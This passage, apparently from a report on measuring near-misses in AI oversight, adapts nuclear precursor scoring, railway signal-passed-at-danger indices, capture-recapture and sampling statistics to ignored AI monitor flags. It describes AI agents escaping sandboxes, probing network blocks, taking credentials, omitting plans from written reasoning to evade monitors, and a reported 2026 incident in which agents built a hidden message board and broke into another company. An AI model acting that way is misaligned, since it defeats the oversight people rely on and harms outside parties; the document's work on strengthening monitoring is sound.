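The solution is to sample in two stages. Software first splits the flags into 500 with high scores and 9,500 with low scores. Reviewers then examine a random sample from each group, taking a much larger share of the high-scoring flags. They call a flag warranted if someone should have taken a protective action given the information available at the time.

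| | High scores | Low scores |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored flags | 500 | 9,500 |
| Flags reviewed | 250 | 475 |
| Warranted flags found | 50 | 2 |
| Flags that each reviewed one represents | 2 | 20 |
| Estimated warranted flags | 100 | 40 |
| 95 percent interval | about 80 to 120 | about 5 to 144 |

The reviewers checked half of the high-scoring flags and found 50 that were warranted, for an estimate of 100. They checked one in 20 of the low-scoring flags and found two, for an estimate of 40. The estimated total is 140 warranted flags that nobody acted on. Combining the samples without adjusting for the different sampling rates would give 52 warranted flags among 725, or 7.2 percent. Applied to all 10,000 flags, that rate gives 717, about five times too many.

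The estimate of 40 is very uncertain because it is based on only two warranted flags. The low-scoring group might contain as few as five warranted flags, or as many as 144, which would be more of the missed dangers than the high-scoring group contains. Reviewing more flags would narrow this range slowly. If reviewers read 1,900 low-scoring flags and found eight warranted, the estimate would still be 40, and the interval would run from about 17 to 79. A company that needs a better answer might do well to improve its detector first, so that fewer real dangers get low scores.

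Reviewers' mistakes also matter far more in the low-scoring group. Suppose reviewers mistake one in every 200 unwarranted flags for warranted. Among 475 flags, that would produce about two mistakes, enough to account for all the warranted flags they found in that group. In the high-scoring group, the same error rate would add only one flag to the 50. A second reviewer who hasn't seen the first one's verdicts should therefore check every low-scoring flag that the first called warranted and a random selection of those the first dismissed.

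Both reviewers should record their own judgement before learning what the original staff decided or what happened afterwards. They can look for harm in a separate step, as the Boston researchers did. For AI flags, they would search the rest of the session and any later security reports or complaints, which are the equivalent of a patient's chart. They should also check some of the flags judged unwarranted, since most of the injuries in Boston followed overrides that had seemed reasonable.

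How far reviewers can generalise from a sample depends on how they draw it. Slight and colleagues sampled from the people who overrode the most alerts. This was a good way to find problems, but they cannot generalise the result to all 14,966 overrides in their data. An AI company that reviews only its most worrying teams would have the same problem. The two-stage sample avoids this limitation because every flag has a known chance of selection.

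### Estimating the events that nobody found

The two-stage sample covers only dangers that the detector flagged. If a company has two detectors, it can use their overlap to estimate how many dangers both missed. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then catch another batch and see how many are marked.

Suppose that a reasoning monitor found 60 confirmed events last year and a network alarm found 40, with 12 events on both lists. The reasoning monitor found 12 of the network alarm's 40 events, or 30 percent. If it also found 30 percent of all events, its 60 finds suggest a total of 200. The general formula is:

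estimated total = (found by the first × found by the second) / found by both

The two detectors together found 88 different events (60 + 40 − 12), so about 112 went unnoticed. This estimate is sensitive to the overlap. If both detectors had found 8 of the same events instead of 12, the estimated total would be 300 rather than 200, and with 16 it would be 150.

The method assumes that the second detector is no more likely to find an event that the first found than one that the first missed. This is often false, because some events are easier to spot. An agent that openly discusses an attack while scanning the network will probably set off both detectors, and one that works quietly may escape both. The overlap is then too large, so the estimate of the total is too low.

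In an extreme case, suppose there were 400 events and neither detector could catch 200 of them. The counts could still be 60, 40 and 12, and the formula would still give 200, with no sign that half the events were missing. Two monitors that both read the model's written reasoning are especially likely to have this problem, since neither can catch an agent that leaves its plans out of the text. A company should pair detectors that work in different ways and treat the result as a minimum.

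The estimate can also be too high. If one detector specialises in stolen passwords and the other in faked test results, they will share few events even if each is excellent. The same error occurs if the company fails to notice that two entries describe the same event, or if it leaves in false alarms, since unrelated false alarms rarely appear in both lists. Reviewers therefore have to confirm the events and match them before anyone applies the formula.

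The hospital comparison illustrates the matching problem. The counts from Classen and colleagues' three methods, 354, 35 and 4, add up exactly to their total of 393. Taken literally, this means no two methods found the same event, and the formula would require dividing by zero. More likely, the researchers credited each event to only one method. That would be a reasonable way to present a total, but it leaves out how many events were found by more than one method, which an overlap estimate needs.

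Replacing one of the detectors with a random sample solves the problem of shared blind spots within the material the sample covers. The outside investigators of the July 2026 incident did something similar with random messages from the agents' board, which exposed the gaps in their transcripts without depending on which agents were easy to find. The messages could not reveal anything the agents had never posted there.

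## Scoring how close an event came to an accident: the nuclear method

A review of ignored flags can pick out the ones that deserved action, but it doesn't rank them. An agent that failed to find any way out of a strong sandbox and an agent that needed only one more password to reach another company's servers might each count as one warranted flag. The NRC has had the same problem with reactor faults since the 1970s, and handles it by estimating how likely each event was to end in an accident.

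The method scores an event by its conditional accident probability, which is the probability of an accident given what investigators know happened and the chance that the remaining barriers would fail. For a reactor, the accident is severe core damage, so the NRC calls its version the conditional core damage probability. A score of 0.001 means that the same situation would lead to severe core damage about once in 1,000 times.

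### The Accident Sequence Precursor programme

In 1975 the NRC published a large study of reactor accidents built on event trees, which are diagrams that start from one event and branch at each barrier according to whether it holds or fails. A committee that reviewed the study in 1978 recommended analysing real precursors in the same way, according to the NRC's *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2020). The NRC set up the Accident Sequence Precursor programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident, as the National Academy of Engineering recounts. The first major report, published in 1982, covered events from 1969 to 1979, of which the NRC selected 52 as significant.

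The programme works mainly from reports that plant owners have to file when certain things go wrong. There were 165 of these in 2024, according to the *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025). Screening removed 141, and analysis of the other 24 found nine precursors. Compulsory reporting missed a tenth, a failed emergency diesel generator at the Waterford plant in Louisiana. It was found through an inspection because the plant had issued no report on it.

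The NRC found 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, the lowest total for any ten-year period in the programme's history. Two of them, both losses of outside electrical power, account for about 65 percent of the total risk. This is the best argument for scoring events, since a plain count would weight all 74 equally.

The programme was still running in 2026, and the NRC published its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026) on 16 June. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) reported that no event at a commercial nuclear plant in fiscal 2025 was serious enough to count as an "abnormal occurrence", the category the NRC uses to report its most significant precursors to Congress.

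### How an analysis works

Staff at Idaho National Laboratory first screen each report against a list of worrying features, such as a shutdown with complications, a loss of outside power or the failure of a safety system. The list also covers any other event that the reviewers think could have damaged the core. This screening eliminates about 85 percent of reports.

An analyst then classifies the event as an initiating event or a degraded condition. An initiating event is a disturbance that shuts the reactor down, such as a loss of outside power. A degraded condition is a fault in equipment that was not needed while it was faulty. The NRC keeps a computer model of each plant, with event trees for the initiating events. If an initiating event occurred, the analyst sets its probability to 1 and the probability of all the others to 0.

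Next, the analyst sets every part that failed to "failed" in the model. The NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook for its analysts, distinguishes real failures from breaches of the rules. A pump that delivers 500 gallons a minute instead of its rated 600 has not failed if 500 is enough to cool the core. Parts that worked or weren't needed during the event keep their normal chance of failure. The software also accounts for shared causes of failure. When one of three diesel generators fails, for example, the modelled chance that a shared cause disables all three rises from about 0.0001 to 0.004.

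The software then follows every path through the tree that ends in core damage:

conditional core damage probability = sum, over all paths to core damage, of the product of the branch probabilities on each path

For a degraded condition, the score is the increase in the probability of core damage while the fault lasted:

increase = probability of core damage over the period with the fault − probability over the same period without it

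Suppose a fault raises a plant's risk of core damage from 10 to 50 in a million per year and lasts three months. The added risk is 40 in a million per year times a quarter of a year, or 10 in a million.

The duration is often uncertain, because a broken standby pump may go unnoticed until its next test. The analyst counts the whole time since the last test if that test broke the pump, or half that time if the pump could have failed at any point since. The analyst usually adds repair time and normally caps the total at one year. The same rules would suit an AI monitor found switched off with no record of when it stopped.

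The analyst also considers whether staff could have recovered from the failures. The NRC normally gives no credit for a recovery unless people would have had enough time, a sign that something was wrong, and a procedure or training to follow. By that standard, an AI company would get little credit for a plan to stop a runaway agent by phoning its owner if it had never practised this.

A second analyst and a manager check the work. If the score is 10⁻⁴ (one in 10,000) or higher, the plant's owner gets 60 days to comment.

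### Thresholds and scores

A degraded condition counts as a precursor if it scores at least 10⁻⁶, or one in a million, and any event that scores at least 10⁻³, or one in 1,000, is a significant precursor. The NRC has set itself a goal of zero significant precursors a year. These are some of the scores in its records:

| Event | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Browns Ferry, 1975 | An engineer's candle started a fire that knocked out one reactor's emergency cooling | 0.4 |
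| Rancho Seco, 1978 | Faulty instruments misled the operators, and a steam generator boiled dry | 0.3 |
| Davis-Besse, 2002 | Corrosion ate into the reactor's lid while two emergency systems had faults | 0.006 |
| Davis-Besse, 1977 | A relief valve stuck open at low power | 0.001 |
| South Texas, 2024 | The plant lost outside electrical power | 0.000004 |

Initiating events can face a higher threshold. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* page explains that each plant's threshold is based on its score for a permanent loss of its normal means of removing heat, if that score is above one in a million. This is meant to exclude routine shutdowns, but the results can look odd. According to Hunter, a transformer fire at Waterford in March 2024 scored 6 in a million and did not count as a precursor because Waterford's threshold is 18 in a million. The loss of power at South Texas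 did count, with a score of 4 in a million. An AI company that used thresholds should keep the scores of rejected events so that someone can later recount them under a different rule.

### Davis-Besse, 2002

During a refuelling shutdown in February 2002, workers at Davis-Besse inspected the nozzles that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel and found three leaking, according to the NRC's *Overview of Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*. Acid in the cooling water had eaten a cavity through the thick steel beside one of them, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold back the coolant over an area of about 16.5 square inches. The owner concluded that that nozzle had probably been leaking for six to eight years.

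Two more faults came to light later that year. After a large leak, the plant's pumps would have had to recirculate water from a sump at the bottom of the building, and loose paint and other debris could have clogged the sump's screen. Because of a design flaw, the high-pressure pumps would probably have broken if the recirculated water had contained even a little fibre.

The NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) scored the three faults together over one year. The most important path began with a large leak through the damaged lid:

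| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| The lid suffers a large leak during the year | 0.03 |
| Debris cuts the flow from the sump below the safe margin | 0.2 |
| The cooling pumps cannot keep working with the reduced flow | 0.8 |
| All three happen | about 0.005 |

Other paths, including smaller leaks, brought the total increase to 0.006. The normal chance of a large leak is 5 in a million per year, so the corrosion had made such a leak about 6,000 times as likely.

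These probabilities came from different sources. The high-pressure pumps failed fairly quickly in the owner's laboratory tests, so the analysts assumed the pumps would fail in any leak that required them to recirculate sump water. For the lid, experts judged how large the cavity had been a year earlier and how fast it was growing, and a simulation combined their judgements with the strength of the metal. For the sump, the analysts considered estimates from 0.1 to 0.4 reasonable and used the geometric mean of those two values, √(0.1 × 0.4) = 0.2.

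A score built this way can't be precise. When the analysts varied the sump figures, the result ranged from a few thousandths to several hundredths. But that whole range lies above the threshold for a significant precursor, so the classification was much more certain than the exact score.

Scoring the faults together also mattered. With a sound lid, the sump fault and the pump fault would each have scored only a few millionths by the NRC's best estimates. They became much more dangerous because a leak had become likely. An AI company that scored a weak sandbox and a broken monitor separately could underestimate the risk if both faults existed in the same week.

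The analysis appeared almost three years after the discovery. That delay is acceptable for a historical ranking, but far too long when someone has to decide what to do about a fault.

### Why a barrier that held gets no full credit

Analysts calculate with a 3 percent chance that the lining at Davis-Besse burst, even though it did not, because they need to tell narrow escapes from minor faults. In every event that ends without core damage, something must have prevented the damage, so if analysts gave full credit to whatever held, all these events would score exactly zero.

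The NRC calls its rule the "failure memory approach". Analysts count each failure that happened as a failure and treat each success as something that could have failed. They treat human actions the same way. If a worker reached a leaking pump just in time to save it, the analyst estimates how likely it was that the worker would have arrived too late.

The Browns Ferry fire is a good case for the rule. Workers kept the core cool with equipment not meant for emergencies. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* points out that such equipment was tested less thoroughly than safety systems are, and that the workers had little time to spare. The NRC's estimate of about a 40 percent chance of core damage seems a fairer description of that day than "no core damage".

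The NRC's method overstates danger slightly, because it counts the barriers that failed during an event but gives no credit to those that held. A barrier that holds in a real emergency has passed a realistic test, which should lower its estimated failure probability a little. Suppose a barrier had failed once in ten earlier tests, which suggests a failure probability of 0.1. One more success makes it one failure in 11, or about 0.09, a reduction of about a tenth. Giving no credit is therefore much closer to the right estimate than giving full credit, which would treat the barrier as certain to work.

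A better version of the objection is that the models leave out real ways of preventing an accident. In a letter requesting comments on a preliminary analysis, the NRC acknowledged that its estimates "could be conservative", meaning too high, because the basic models omitted some backup equipment and recovery actions. The review was meant to correct such omissions. It is sensible to add the missing equipment to the tree with a realistic chance of failure, but not to lower the score just because the event ended well.

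Deciding which circumstances to hold fixed is harder. The stuck valve at Davis-Besse in 1977 scored only 0.001, probably in large part because the reactor happened to be running at low power. When a hurricane cut the power to the St. Lucie plant in 1979, the reactor was shut down, but the NRC assumed a 75 percent chance that the outage could have happened with the reactor running. Both approaches are defensible, but they measure different things. If the agent in an AI event happened to be in an unusually strong sandbox, an analyst can score the event as it happened or allow for the other sandboxes in which it might have happened, and should state which approach they used.

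### An AI event as an illustration

Nobody seems to have published a score of this kind for an AI event, so this example and all its probabilities are invented. An agent tries to leave its sandbox. A detector flags the attempt, but nobody stops the agent. The accident would be the theft of data from an outside service, and three barriers could still prevent it. A network block may keep the agent in. If it gets out, the service's defences may keep it away from the data. If it breaks in, someone may respond to later alerts and stop it before it takes anything.

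The network block fails with probability 0.1, the outside service's defences fail with probability 0.2, and the later alerts come too late with probability 0.5. The second and third probabilities are conditional on the earlier barriers having failed.

| Network block | Outside defences | Later alerts | Result | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds | Not needed | Not needed | The agent stays inside | 0.9 |
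| Fails | Hold | Not needed | The agent gets out but cannot break in | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 |
| Fails | Fail | In time | The agent breaks in, and staff stop it | 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.01 |
| Fails | Fail | Too late | The agent steals data | 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.01 |

Only the last path ends in the accident, so the score is 0.01. It remains 0.01 even if the network block stopped the agent that day. If investigators find that the block had failed, they set its probability of failure to 1, and the score rises to 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1.

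The tree also includes the ignored flag as a barrier that failed. Suppose reviewers normally fail to act on 30 percent of such flags. When the detector raised the flag, the probability of an accident was 0.3 × 0.01, or 0.003. Once reviewers had missed the chance to act, the probability was 0.01. Ignoring the flag therefore more than tripled the probability of an accident, and a company could use this comparison to find where faster reviewing would help most.

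Analysts score a degraded condition in a similar way. Suppose the tool that raises the later alerts breaks for a month, so those alerts always come too late. The chance that an escape attempt nobody stops will end in theft then rises from 0.01 to 0.02. If agents typically make three such attempts a month, the fault adds about 0.03 to that month's probability of an accident.

0.01 is ten times the nuclear threshold for a significant precursor. But the nuclear thresholds suit accidents as serious as reactor core damage, and a stolen customer list is much less serious. An AI company would need separate thresholds for each kind of accident, with lower ones for the worst.

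The score applies only if the danger was real. If reviewers cannot decide whether the agent was trying to escape or installing software, they can multiply the score by the probability they assign to the flag being right. At 50 percent, a score of 0.01 becomes 0.005.

### Where the probabilities could come from

One way to estimate the chance that a barrier fails is to replay the event. A company can restore the agent to the moment of the flag, inside a sealed copy of the system with an imitation of the outside service, and let it continue many times. If the agent gets past the network block in 3 of 30 replays, the estimate is 10 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about 2 to 27 percent. Small probabilities require many more replays. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a barrier fails less than once in 1,000 tries would take about 3,000 replays without a failure.

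Replays may also differ from the original event. An agent may behave differently if it notices that the outside service is an imitation. In the July 2026 incident, the agents were responding to messages from one another, so replaying a single agent would not have recreated the situation. Replaying also requires the company to keep the model available, which OpenAI did not do for the outside investigators of that incident.

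Testing each barrier separately is usually easier. The company can hire people to attack its network block, or run a new monitor over old records, as OpenAI did when it tested its tool-call reviewer on records of the July incident. It could use logs of response times to estimate the probability that later alerts come too late. If an agent typically needs two hours to find and copy data, and half of the company's responses to similar alerts took longer than that, 0.5 is a reasonable estimate. The outside service's defences are the hardest to test, since the company can't attack them without permission and may not know which service an agent will choose.

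Expert judgement has to fill the remaining gaps, as it did at Davis-Besse. The company could ask several security engineers to each give a range before hearing the others' answers, and record their reasons. This works only if the engineers know what state the barriers are in. OpenAI's responders on 27 June 2026 apparently did not know that agents controlled the package server, so any estimate they gave that day would probably have been far too low.

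Errors in the separate probabilities multiply. If each of the three probabilities in the invented example could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the true score could be anywhere from 0.0004 to 0.18. A company should therefore publish the range along with the score and give little weight to the difference between 0.01 and 0.02. Ranking events is somewhat more reliable, because an overestimate for the network block inflates the scores of all the events that depend on that block and may barely change their order.

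### What reactors have and AI lacks

The NRC has a model of each whole plant and has been correcting these models for decades. Its methods draw on analyses of more than 900 precursors. Even so, the models have had large gaps, and the NRC finished adding earthquakes to all of them only in December 2017. AI companies have no comparable model of their systems. An event tree drawn at OpenAI in the spring of 2026 might well have had a branch for the block on internet access, but probably not one for a package server that agents could turn into a message board and a way into the rest of the network. A missing branch counts as a probability of zero, so an incomplete tree tends to make events look safer than they were.

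Reactor hardware also changes slowly. Many plants use similar pumps and valves for decades, so the NRC can estimate how often they fail from the whole industry's experience. A new AI model can make an old estimate for an AI barrier useless within months. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, escaped AISI's weakest simulated sandbox unnoticed in a far larger share of its attempts than earlier models did, though the sandbox was equally weak for all of them. The probability that an AI barrier fails therefore depends on the model as well as the barrier, and the company has to measure it again after each release.

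Unlike pumps, agents also retry after a failed attempt. If the network block fails in 10 percent of attempts and an agent makes ten attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65 percent, assuming the attempts are independent. The analyst has to decide whether a failure probability of 0.1 covers one attempt or everything the agent would try before someone stopped it. For a persistent agent, the right quantity is the probability across all attempts, which may be several times larger.

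The last advantage of the nuclear method is that everyone agrees on the end state. Core damage is a fairly clear physical condition, and preventing it matters at every plant. AI events could end in data theft, a death, a model that escapes its developer's control, or something that nobody has listed. The score for the July incident depends on which end state counts as the accident. If it is a break-in at another company, the incident was itself an accident, and there is no closeness to score. If it is an agent permanently out of human control, the incident was a precursor, and any score would be mostly guesswork. A company can score the same event against two or three end states, but it should never add or compare those scores, because they measure different things.

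These gaps are good reasons not to trust an AI score as an absolute probability, but calculating one can still help. Drawing the tree forces people to name the barriers they think remain, so someone else can check whether they exist. On 27 June, that exercise might have been more useful than the score, because the agents had already got round the block on internet access a month earlier.

### Defining incidents by steps toward a threat

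A simpler approach is to take a threat that someone has already described and count how many of the steps toward it occurred in the event. The NRC's screening list works roughly like this. A loss of outside power harms nobody, but the list includes it because it is the first step of a well-understood path to core damage.

Even the definitions of AI incidents that include cases without harm mostly don't name the steps that lead to an accident. California's SB 53 comes closest, but it covers only one step, a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. The deception may hurt nobody, but it removes a barrier in any sequence in which people lose control of a model.

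A fuller definition would list the steps leading to each threat. For an agent breaking into another company's systems, the steps might be forbidden network access, control of a machine outside the sandbox, possession of someone else's credentials, and entry to the company's systems. A developer could then agree to treat as an incident any event that reached the first step. By that rule, OpenAI would have had an incident in late May 2026, when a team found forbidden internet access. Under a definition that requires harm to outsiders, the first incident would have been the break-in that began on 11 July.

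Steps are easier to agree on than probabilities, because an agent either has the credentials or does not. But the number of steps is a poor measure of how close an event came to an accident. If one barrier remains and it fails once in 1,000 times, an accident is much less likely than if two remain and each fails half the time, which gives a chance of one in four. It makes sense to use the steps to decide which events to examine and the event tree to rank them, as the NRC does with its screening list and scores.

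A list of steps also covers only the threats its writers imagined. An improvised message board for agents would probably not have been on anyone's list in early 2026. The NRC's catch-all, which lets reviewers keep any event that worries them, would be even more useful for AI than for reactors, because researchers have studied reactor accidents for 50 years.

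## Following trends: what railways learned from signals passed at danger

The nuclear method scores one event at a time. A company also needs to know whether its agents are becoming more dangerous from one quarter to the next, and railways have tracked a similar trend for decades. When a train passes a red signal without permission, British railways call it a signal passed at danger, or SPAD. They count these events, rank them by risk and investigate them.

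A SPAD is much like an ignored warning, but not identical. Many drivers see the red signal, brake too late and stop a few metres past it. Others misread the signal or never notice it. Under the reason codes for AI flags, these three cases would be "late", "misread" and "not seen".

### Counting and ranking

Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), reported 305 SPADs on the main line in the year to March 2025, 18 more than the year before (*Rail safety April 2024 to March 2025*, 2025). The low point was 203, in the pandemic year to March 2021.

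Few of these events come close to a collision. The Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB), an industry body, therefore scores each one. RSSB's *SPAD Risk Ranking Tool* serves both to measure the change in risk from year to year and to guide investigations. As Zhao, Stow and Harrison (2016), in *Estimating the frequency of trains approaching red signals*, explain, scores run from 0 to 28, and each extra point doubles the risk:

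risk of one SPAD relative to another = 2^(difference in score)

A SPAD that scores 20 therefore carries about 1,000 times the risk of one that scores 10. The score reflects how close the train came to the conflict point, where it could have hit another train, and how bad a collision would have been, given the speed, the strength of the carriages and the number of passengers. The NRC's score for reactors covers only the probability of one kind of accident.

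In 2013/14 there were 293 SPADs, of which 16 scored at least 20, the level that RSSB calls potentially severe. Those few events contribute most of the total risk, so risk and count can move in different directions. Suppose a railway has 20 SPADs in one month, all scoring 10, and six the next month, five scoring 10 and one scoring 20. The count falls by 70 percent, but the total risk is about 50 times as high.

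RSSB's *Train operations* attributes a significant rise in the risk measure for signals passed at danger (SPADs) in 2023/24 to a fairly small number of trains that reached the conflict point. The number of SPADs kept rising the following year, while ORR described the number of high-risk events as relatively stable.

The risk total is a better guide to danger than the count, but it varies much more from year to year. One SPAD that scores 26 outweighs 60 that score 20, so one incident can determine the year's trend. It makes sense to publish both.

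A new barrier can also reduce the risk from SPADs more than it reduces their number. After 2001, British railways introduced the Train Protection and Warning System, which automatically brakes a train that passes a protected red signal or approaches one too fast. Zhao and colleagues report that the risk from SPADs fell by 90 percent between 2001 and 2014. The number of SPADs fell much less, because a train that the system stops just past the signal still counts as one.

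### One index for many kinds of event

SPADs are only one kind of precursor to a train accident. Landslips, failing bridges and slippery rails are others, and adding up the raw numbers would make little sense. RSSB combines them in its Precursor Indicator Model, which weights each type of event by the harm it would cause on average:

index = sum, over all event types, of (number of events × modelled harm per event)

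The unit of harm is "fatalities and weighted injuries", which counts an injury as a fraction of a death, traditionally a tenth for a major injury. If one in 1,000 events of a certain type leads to an accident, and the average accident does as much harm as two deaths, each event of that type has a weight of 0.002. A hundred of them add 0.2 to the index.

The parts of the index are often more informative than the total. For 2024–25, ORR reported that the risks from SPADs and slippery rails had declined. It also reported that landslips and other earthwork failures, often after bad weather, were a major contributor to harm. RSSB's *Asset integrity* reported that the risk from failing structures was at its lowest in more than five years. Network Rail, which owns most of the track, recorded 29 train accident incidents with high potential for harm, down from 33.

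An AI company could build the same kind of index from its ignored warnings. The table uses invented weights and counts and covers only warnings that reviewers have confirmed as real dangers.

| Ignored warning | Weight | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent probes a network block | 0.001 | 40 | 80 |
| Agent obtains someone else's password | 0.02 | 5 | 4 |
| Agent enters an outside system | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
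| **Count** | | 46 | 84 |
| **Index** | | 0.34 | 0.16 |

Although the count has nearly doubled, the index has halved. Most of that fall comes from one event that did not recur, and a different guess at that event's weight would change the result. The railway weights are based on a long history of accidents, and no AI company has such a history. For now, an AI company would probably do better to publish the individual rows rather than the total.

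Weights also change as models improve. RSSB's *Latest Updates in Risk and Safety Intelligence* describes improvements to the national index in March 2022. When a company revises its weights, it also has to recalculate earlier periods, or the revision will look like a change in danger.

### Ladbroke Grove

On the morning of 5 October 1999, a Thames Trains commuter train left Paddington station in London and passed signal SN109 at red. It ran into the path of an incoming express near Ladbroke Grove, and the trains collided at a combined speed of about 130 mph. The crash and the fire that followed killed 31 people, including both drivers, and injured more than 400.

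The public inquiry, led by the Scottish judge Lord Cullen, found that trains had passed SN109 at danger eight times since August 1993, which put it among the 22 signals in the country most often passed at danger. Bridges and overhead electrical equipment partly hid the signal until trains were quite close, and its red light was unusually placed to the side of the others. Cullen concluded that the poor view and the low sun had probably led the driver, Michael Hodder, to believe that he could proceed.

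Hodder had qualified about two weeks earlier. A horn sounded in his cab as he reached SN109, and he pressed a button to cancel it, which also stopped the brakes from coming on automatically. Drivers cancelled the horn many times in an ordinary day, and it made the same sound for yellow signals as for red ones.

Railtrack, which then owned the track and signals, could convene a signal sighting committee, a group that inspects a signal from the driver's point of view and can recommend moving it. It had not done this for SN109, despite the eight SPADs there. Cullen blamed poor management, and also found that nobody higher up checked whether the people responsible for convening these committees were doing so. Railtrack had also failed to act on the recommendations of an inquiry into a serious SPAD at the same signal in February 1998.

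Railtrack could not have used the count to predict where the next accident would happen. SN109 stands out only in hindsight, since the other 21 signals on the list had similar records and none of them led to a crash like this one. But Railtrack did not need to predict the location, because inspecting all 22 signals would have been a small burden compared with the crash.

The railway recorded the danger well but had no reliable way of deciding what to do about it. An AI company could avoid this by requiring action once ignored warnings reach a set number. For example, after a second ignored warning about the same server or evaluation within three months, the company could require a named person to review it within a week and someone else to check that the review took place. At OpenAI, such a rule would have applied on 5 July 2026, when the package server set off its second alert in eight days.

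### How often trains meet a red signal

A signal can have many SPADs because drivers find it hard to see, or because trains meet it at red unusually often. To tell which, an analyst needs to know the signal's exposure, the number of trains that approached it at red. For a long time nobody had reliable figures, so railways divided SPADs by the distance trains had travelled, or estimated red signals from surveys of drivers. Zhao and colleagues mention a Dutch team that wanted to explain why freight trains had 2.6 times as many SPADs as passenger trains, but lacked data on red signals.

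Zhao and colleagues found a way to count red approaches from data that Network Rail publishes live. One stream gives the times when each train enters and leaves a section of track, and another gives the times when each signal changes to or from red. If the signal ahead was already clear when the train entered the section, the approach does not count as red. If the signal was red, the program measures the time between the signal clearing and the train passing it. A gap of 25 seconds or less suggests the train was waiting at the signal. A longer gap suggests the signal cleared while the train was still some way off, unless the train was standing at a platform.

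The team applied this method to about 1.8 million approaches to 892 signals over three months. Trains met a red signal in 3.3 percent of approaches, but the rate ranged from 1.5 to 6.9 percent across areas. The method seems fairly accurate. When the researchers compared 551 approaches with replays of the signallers' displays, 526 matched, and most of the others were missing from the data.

The figure of 3.3 percent depends on how a red approach is defined, though. It leaves out another 5.3 percent of approaches, in which the signal was red at first but cleared before the train had to stop. Including those would raise the exposure to 8.6 percent and cut the rate of SPADs per red approach by more than half, with no change in driving.

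Trains had to stop at signal ET776 in Scotland on 16 percent of approaches, compared with 2 percent across the seven areas in the study. This greater exposure could explain why trains passed it at danger in both July 2011 and January 2014, even if drivers there were no more careless and the signal was no harder to see than elsewhere. Most of the red approaches involved empty trains. All 233 empty trains that crossed to the other line or to the sidings met the signal at red, while none of the 711 ordinary passenger services did.

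Empty trains have a poor record nationally too. RSSB reports that they made up about 4 percent of trains but 18 percent of SPADs over 20 years, which makes an empty train about five times as likely as another train to have a SPAD. Their drivers probably meet more red signals. They may also pay less attention, since slips and lapses such as distraction caused 70 percent of the empty-train SPADs whose cause is known. Nobody can say how much each explanation contributes without knowing how many red signals these drivers met.

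High exposure can explain a signal's SPADs, but it doesn't justify ignoring them. If trains meet a signal at red eight times as often as other signals and pass it at the usual rate, it is eight times as likely to be the scene of a SPAD. The rate helps to choose the remedy. A signal with a high rate may need moving, while one with a normal rate and high exposure may need a different timetable. Kohls and Watson, in *SPAD*, propose simulating a new timetable to find out how often drivers will see red signals. Eight SPADs at SN109 would have justified an inspection whether the explanation was a high rate or high exposure.

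Railways can now routinely make this comparison, though not everywhere. In 2019, RSSB and the University of Huddersfield released a toolkit based on the research that covers about half of British train movements, according to Rail Technical Strategy's *Data fusion tells us the number of signals approached at red*. RSSB's *Risk and Safety Intelligence Update* announced an enhanced version in 2025.

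### Testing a trend in ignored warnings

Suppose an AI company records 12 ignored warnings in 1 million agent-hours, then 20 in the next 2 million. The count has risen by two thirds, but the rate has fallen from 12 to 10 per million agent-hours, so the trend could look bad or good depending on which measure the company uses. Both impressions may be wrong because the numbers are so small.

The conditional binomial test takes the total, 32 warnings, as given and asks how they would split between the two periods if the underlying rate had not changed. The second period has two thirds of the agent-hours, so each warning has a two-thirds chance of falling in it:

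expected warnings in the second period = 32 × 2/3 = about 21.3

The actual number was 20, barely below that. The p-value is the sum of the binomial probabilities of every split no more likely than the one observed, which comes to 0.71. If the rate had stayed the same, a split at least this unusual would happen 71 percent of the time, so the figures are no evidence of change in either direction.

They aren't good evidence that the rate was stable either. The second rate is 0.83 times the first, but the 95 percent interval for that ratio runs from about 0.4 to 1.9, so the true rate could have fallen by more than half or almost doubled. If a company reported "no significant change" without the interval, readers couldn't see how uncertain the estimate was.

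The same test is useful for the official SPAD figures. If exposure was the same in both years, the rise from 287 to 305 has a p-value of about 0.5, so it could easily be chance. The rise from 203 in the pandemic year to 305 is far too large to be chance. Greater exposure could still explain the rise, since fewer trains ran during the pandemic, but it would explain all of it only if trains met about 50 percent more red signals in 2024–25 than in the pandemic year.

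The test assumes that warnings occur independently, and AI agents often break this assumption. If 15 of the 20 warnings came from one group of agents sharing a message board, they are closer to one event than to 15. The company should therefore run the test on events rather than individual warnings. It should also be wary of running the test too many times. If it tests 20 types of warning separately and none has really changed, there is up to a 64 percent chance that at least one will show a "significant" trend at the usual 5 percent level.

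Agent-hours have the same weakness as train-kilometres, because an hour of one kind of work can offer far more opportunities for trouble than an hour of another. The 12 and 20 warnings could break down like this:

| Work | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| Office tasks | 2 in 0.8 million hours (2.5 per million) | 8 in 1.8 million hours (4.4 per million) |
| Security tests | 10 in 0.2 million hours (50 per million) | 12 in 0.2 million hours (60 per million) |
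| **All** | 12 in 1 million hours (12 per million) | 20 in 2 million hours (10 per million) |

The rate has risen for both kinds of work but fallen overall, because the company added a million hours of fairly safe office tasks. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, but the same reversal can happen with much larger numbers. A company should at least report rates separately for each kind of work.

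A closer equivalent of a red approach would be a moment when an agent meets an obstacle it can pass only by breaking a rule, such as a blocked connection or a task it can't solve honestly. Software can easily count blocked connections. Tasks an agent can't solve are harder to identify in advance, but OpenAI could have counted the 198 tasks in its evaluation that no model had ever solved.

### False trends from changes in monitoring

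Dividing by exposure doesn't help if the detector itself has changed. For warnings about real dangers, the count is a product of four things:

ignored warnings = dangerous events × share monitored × share flagged × share of flags ignored

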